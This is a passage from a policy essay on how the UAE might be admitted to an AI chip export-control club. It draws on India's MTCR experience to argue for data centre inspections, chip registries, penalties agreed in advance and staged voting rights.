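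A letter promising to follow the MTCR's guidelines proves little by itself. Export Compliance Daily (2024) describes a SIPRI study in which just over a third of the non-member states examined had adopted a current or recent version of the regime's control list. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* lists both Israel and China as having agreed to apply the guidelines, which shows how much the meaning of such a promise can vary.

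Data centre inspectors could compare the chips installed with those that manufacturers had shipped, and examine records of who owned each customer. Trager and colleagues suggest a registry in which every AI chip has a unique identity number. Inspectors could establish that the chips were still in Abu Dhabi, but could not easily establish what a customer in another country had used them for. O'Keefe describes early proposals for hardware that would verify how chips were used without exposing trade secrets, but warns that nobody knows how well it would withstand a well-equipped adversary.

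India chose which of its reactors to open to inspection and kept eight closed. If the UAE could do the same with data centres, a customer that wanted to avoid scrutiny would rent from an uninspected one. Inspections should therefore cover every site above a certain size, except perhaps small military ones. The Emirati government may find this hard to accept, and might want the same power India has to approve foreign inspections of its companies. The Pax Silica declaration, in the copy published by the Lithuanian government, already commits its signatories to seek "trusted information networks", including data centres, but contains nothing about inspecting them.

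The UAE has reached part of the easier licensing stage before completing the earlier stages. Its government agencies already buy advanced chips without a licence, and G42's permission to do so lasts until April 2027. American officials could use that deadline to ask for inspection results, compare the number of chips approved with the number accounted for, and check how quickly the UAE had acted on suspicious customers.

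Money is a poor substitute for this evidence. *Trump weaponises AI chips as global bargaining tool* (2026) reports that the United States made Emirati chip licences conditional on a dollar of investment in America for every dollar spent. If that is accurate, the condition shows what the UAE was willing to pay, but not where the chips will go.

India's record is also a reason to agree on penalties in advance, since neither its nuclear waiver nor its A:5 status came with automatic penalties. The United States and the UAE could agree that a specified number of missing chips, or a refusal to admit inspectors, would restore the licence requirement until the UAE gave an explanation.

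The Pax Silica partners could give the UAE a seat on the AI security and resilience working group, one of those they proposed in November 2026. The group could draft common rules for checking data centre customers, and the UAE would bring practical experience of running large sites. The other members could see whether it shared the names of customers it had turned away and how quickly it adopted what the group agreed, and they would not have to give it a veto. India had no such trial before it joined the MTCR, which allows no observers, so members began to find out whether it was "difficult" only after it could block their decisions.

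A vote would let the UAE take part in decisions on the control list, the guidelines and new members, while each government kept control of its own licences. Little would remain to be checked by this stage, so the decision to grant a vote would have to rest on several years of inspection results and the UAE's record in the working group. The founders would also have to decide what the vote could block. The UAE cut off relations with Qatar from 2017 to 2021, though both now belong to Pax Silica. Under consensus, whichever of them entered a chip club first could have kept the other out during those years. A two-thirds rule for admissions would stop a single member from doing this. The club could still require consensus for changes to the control list if the founders thought Emirati cooperation was worth the risk of delay.
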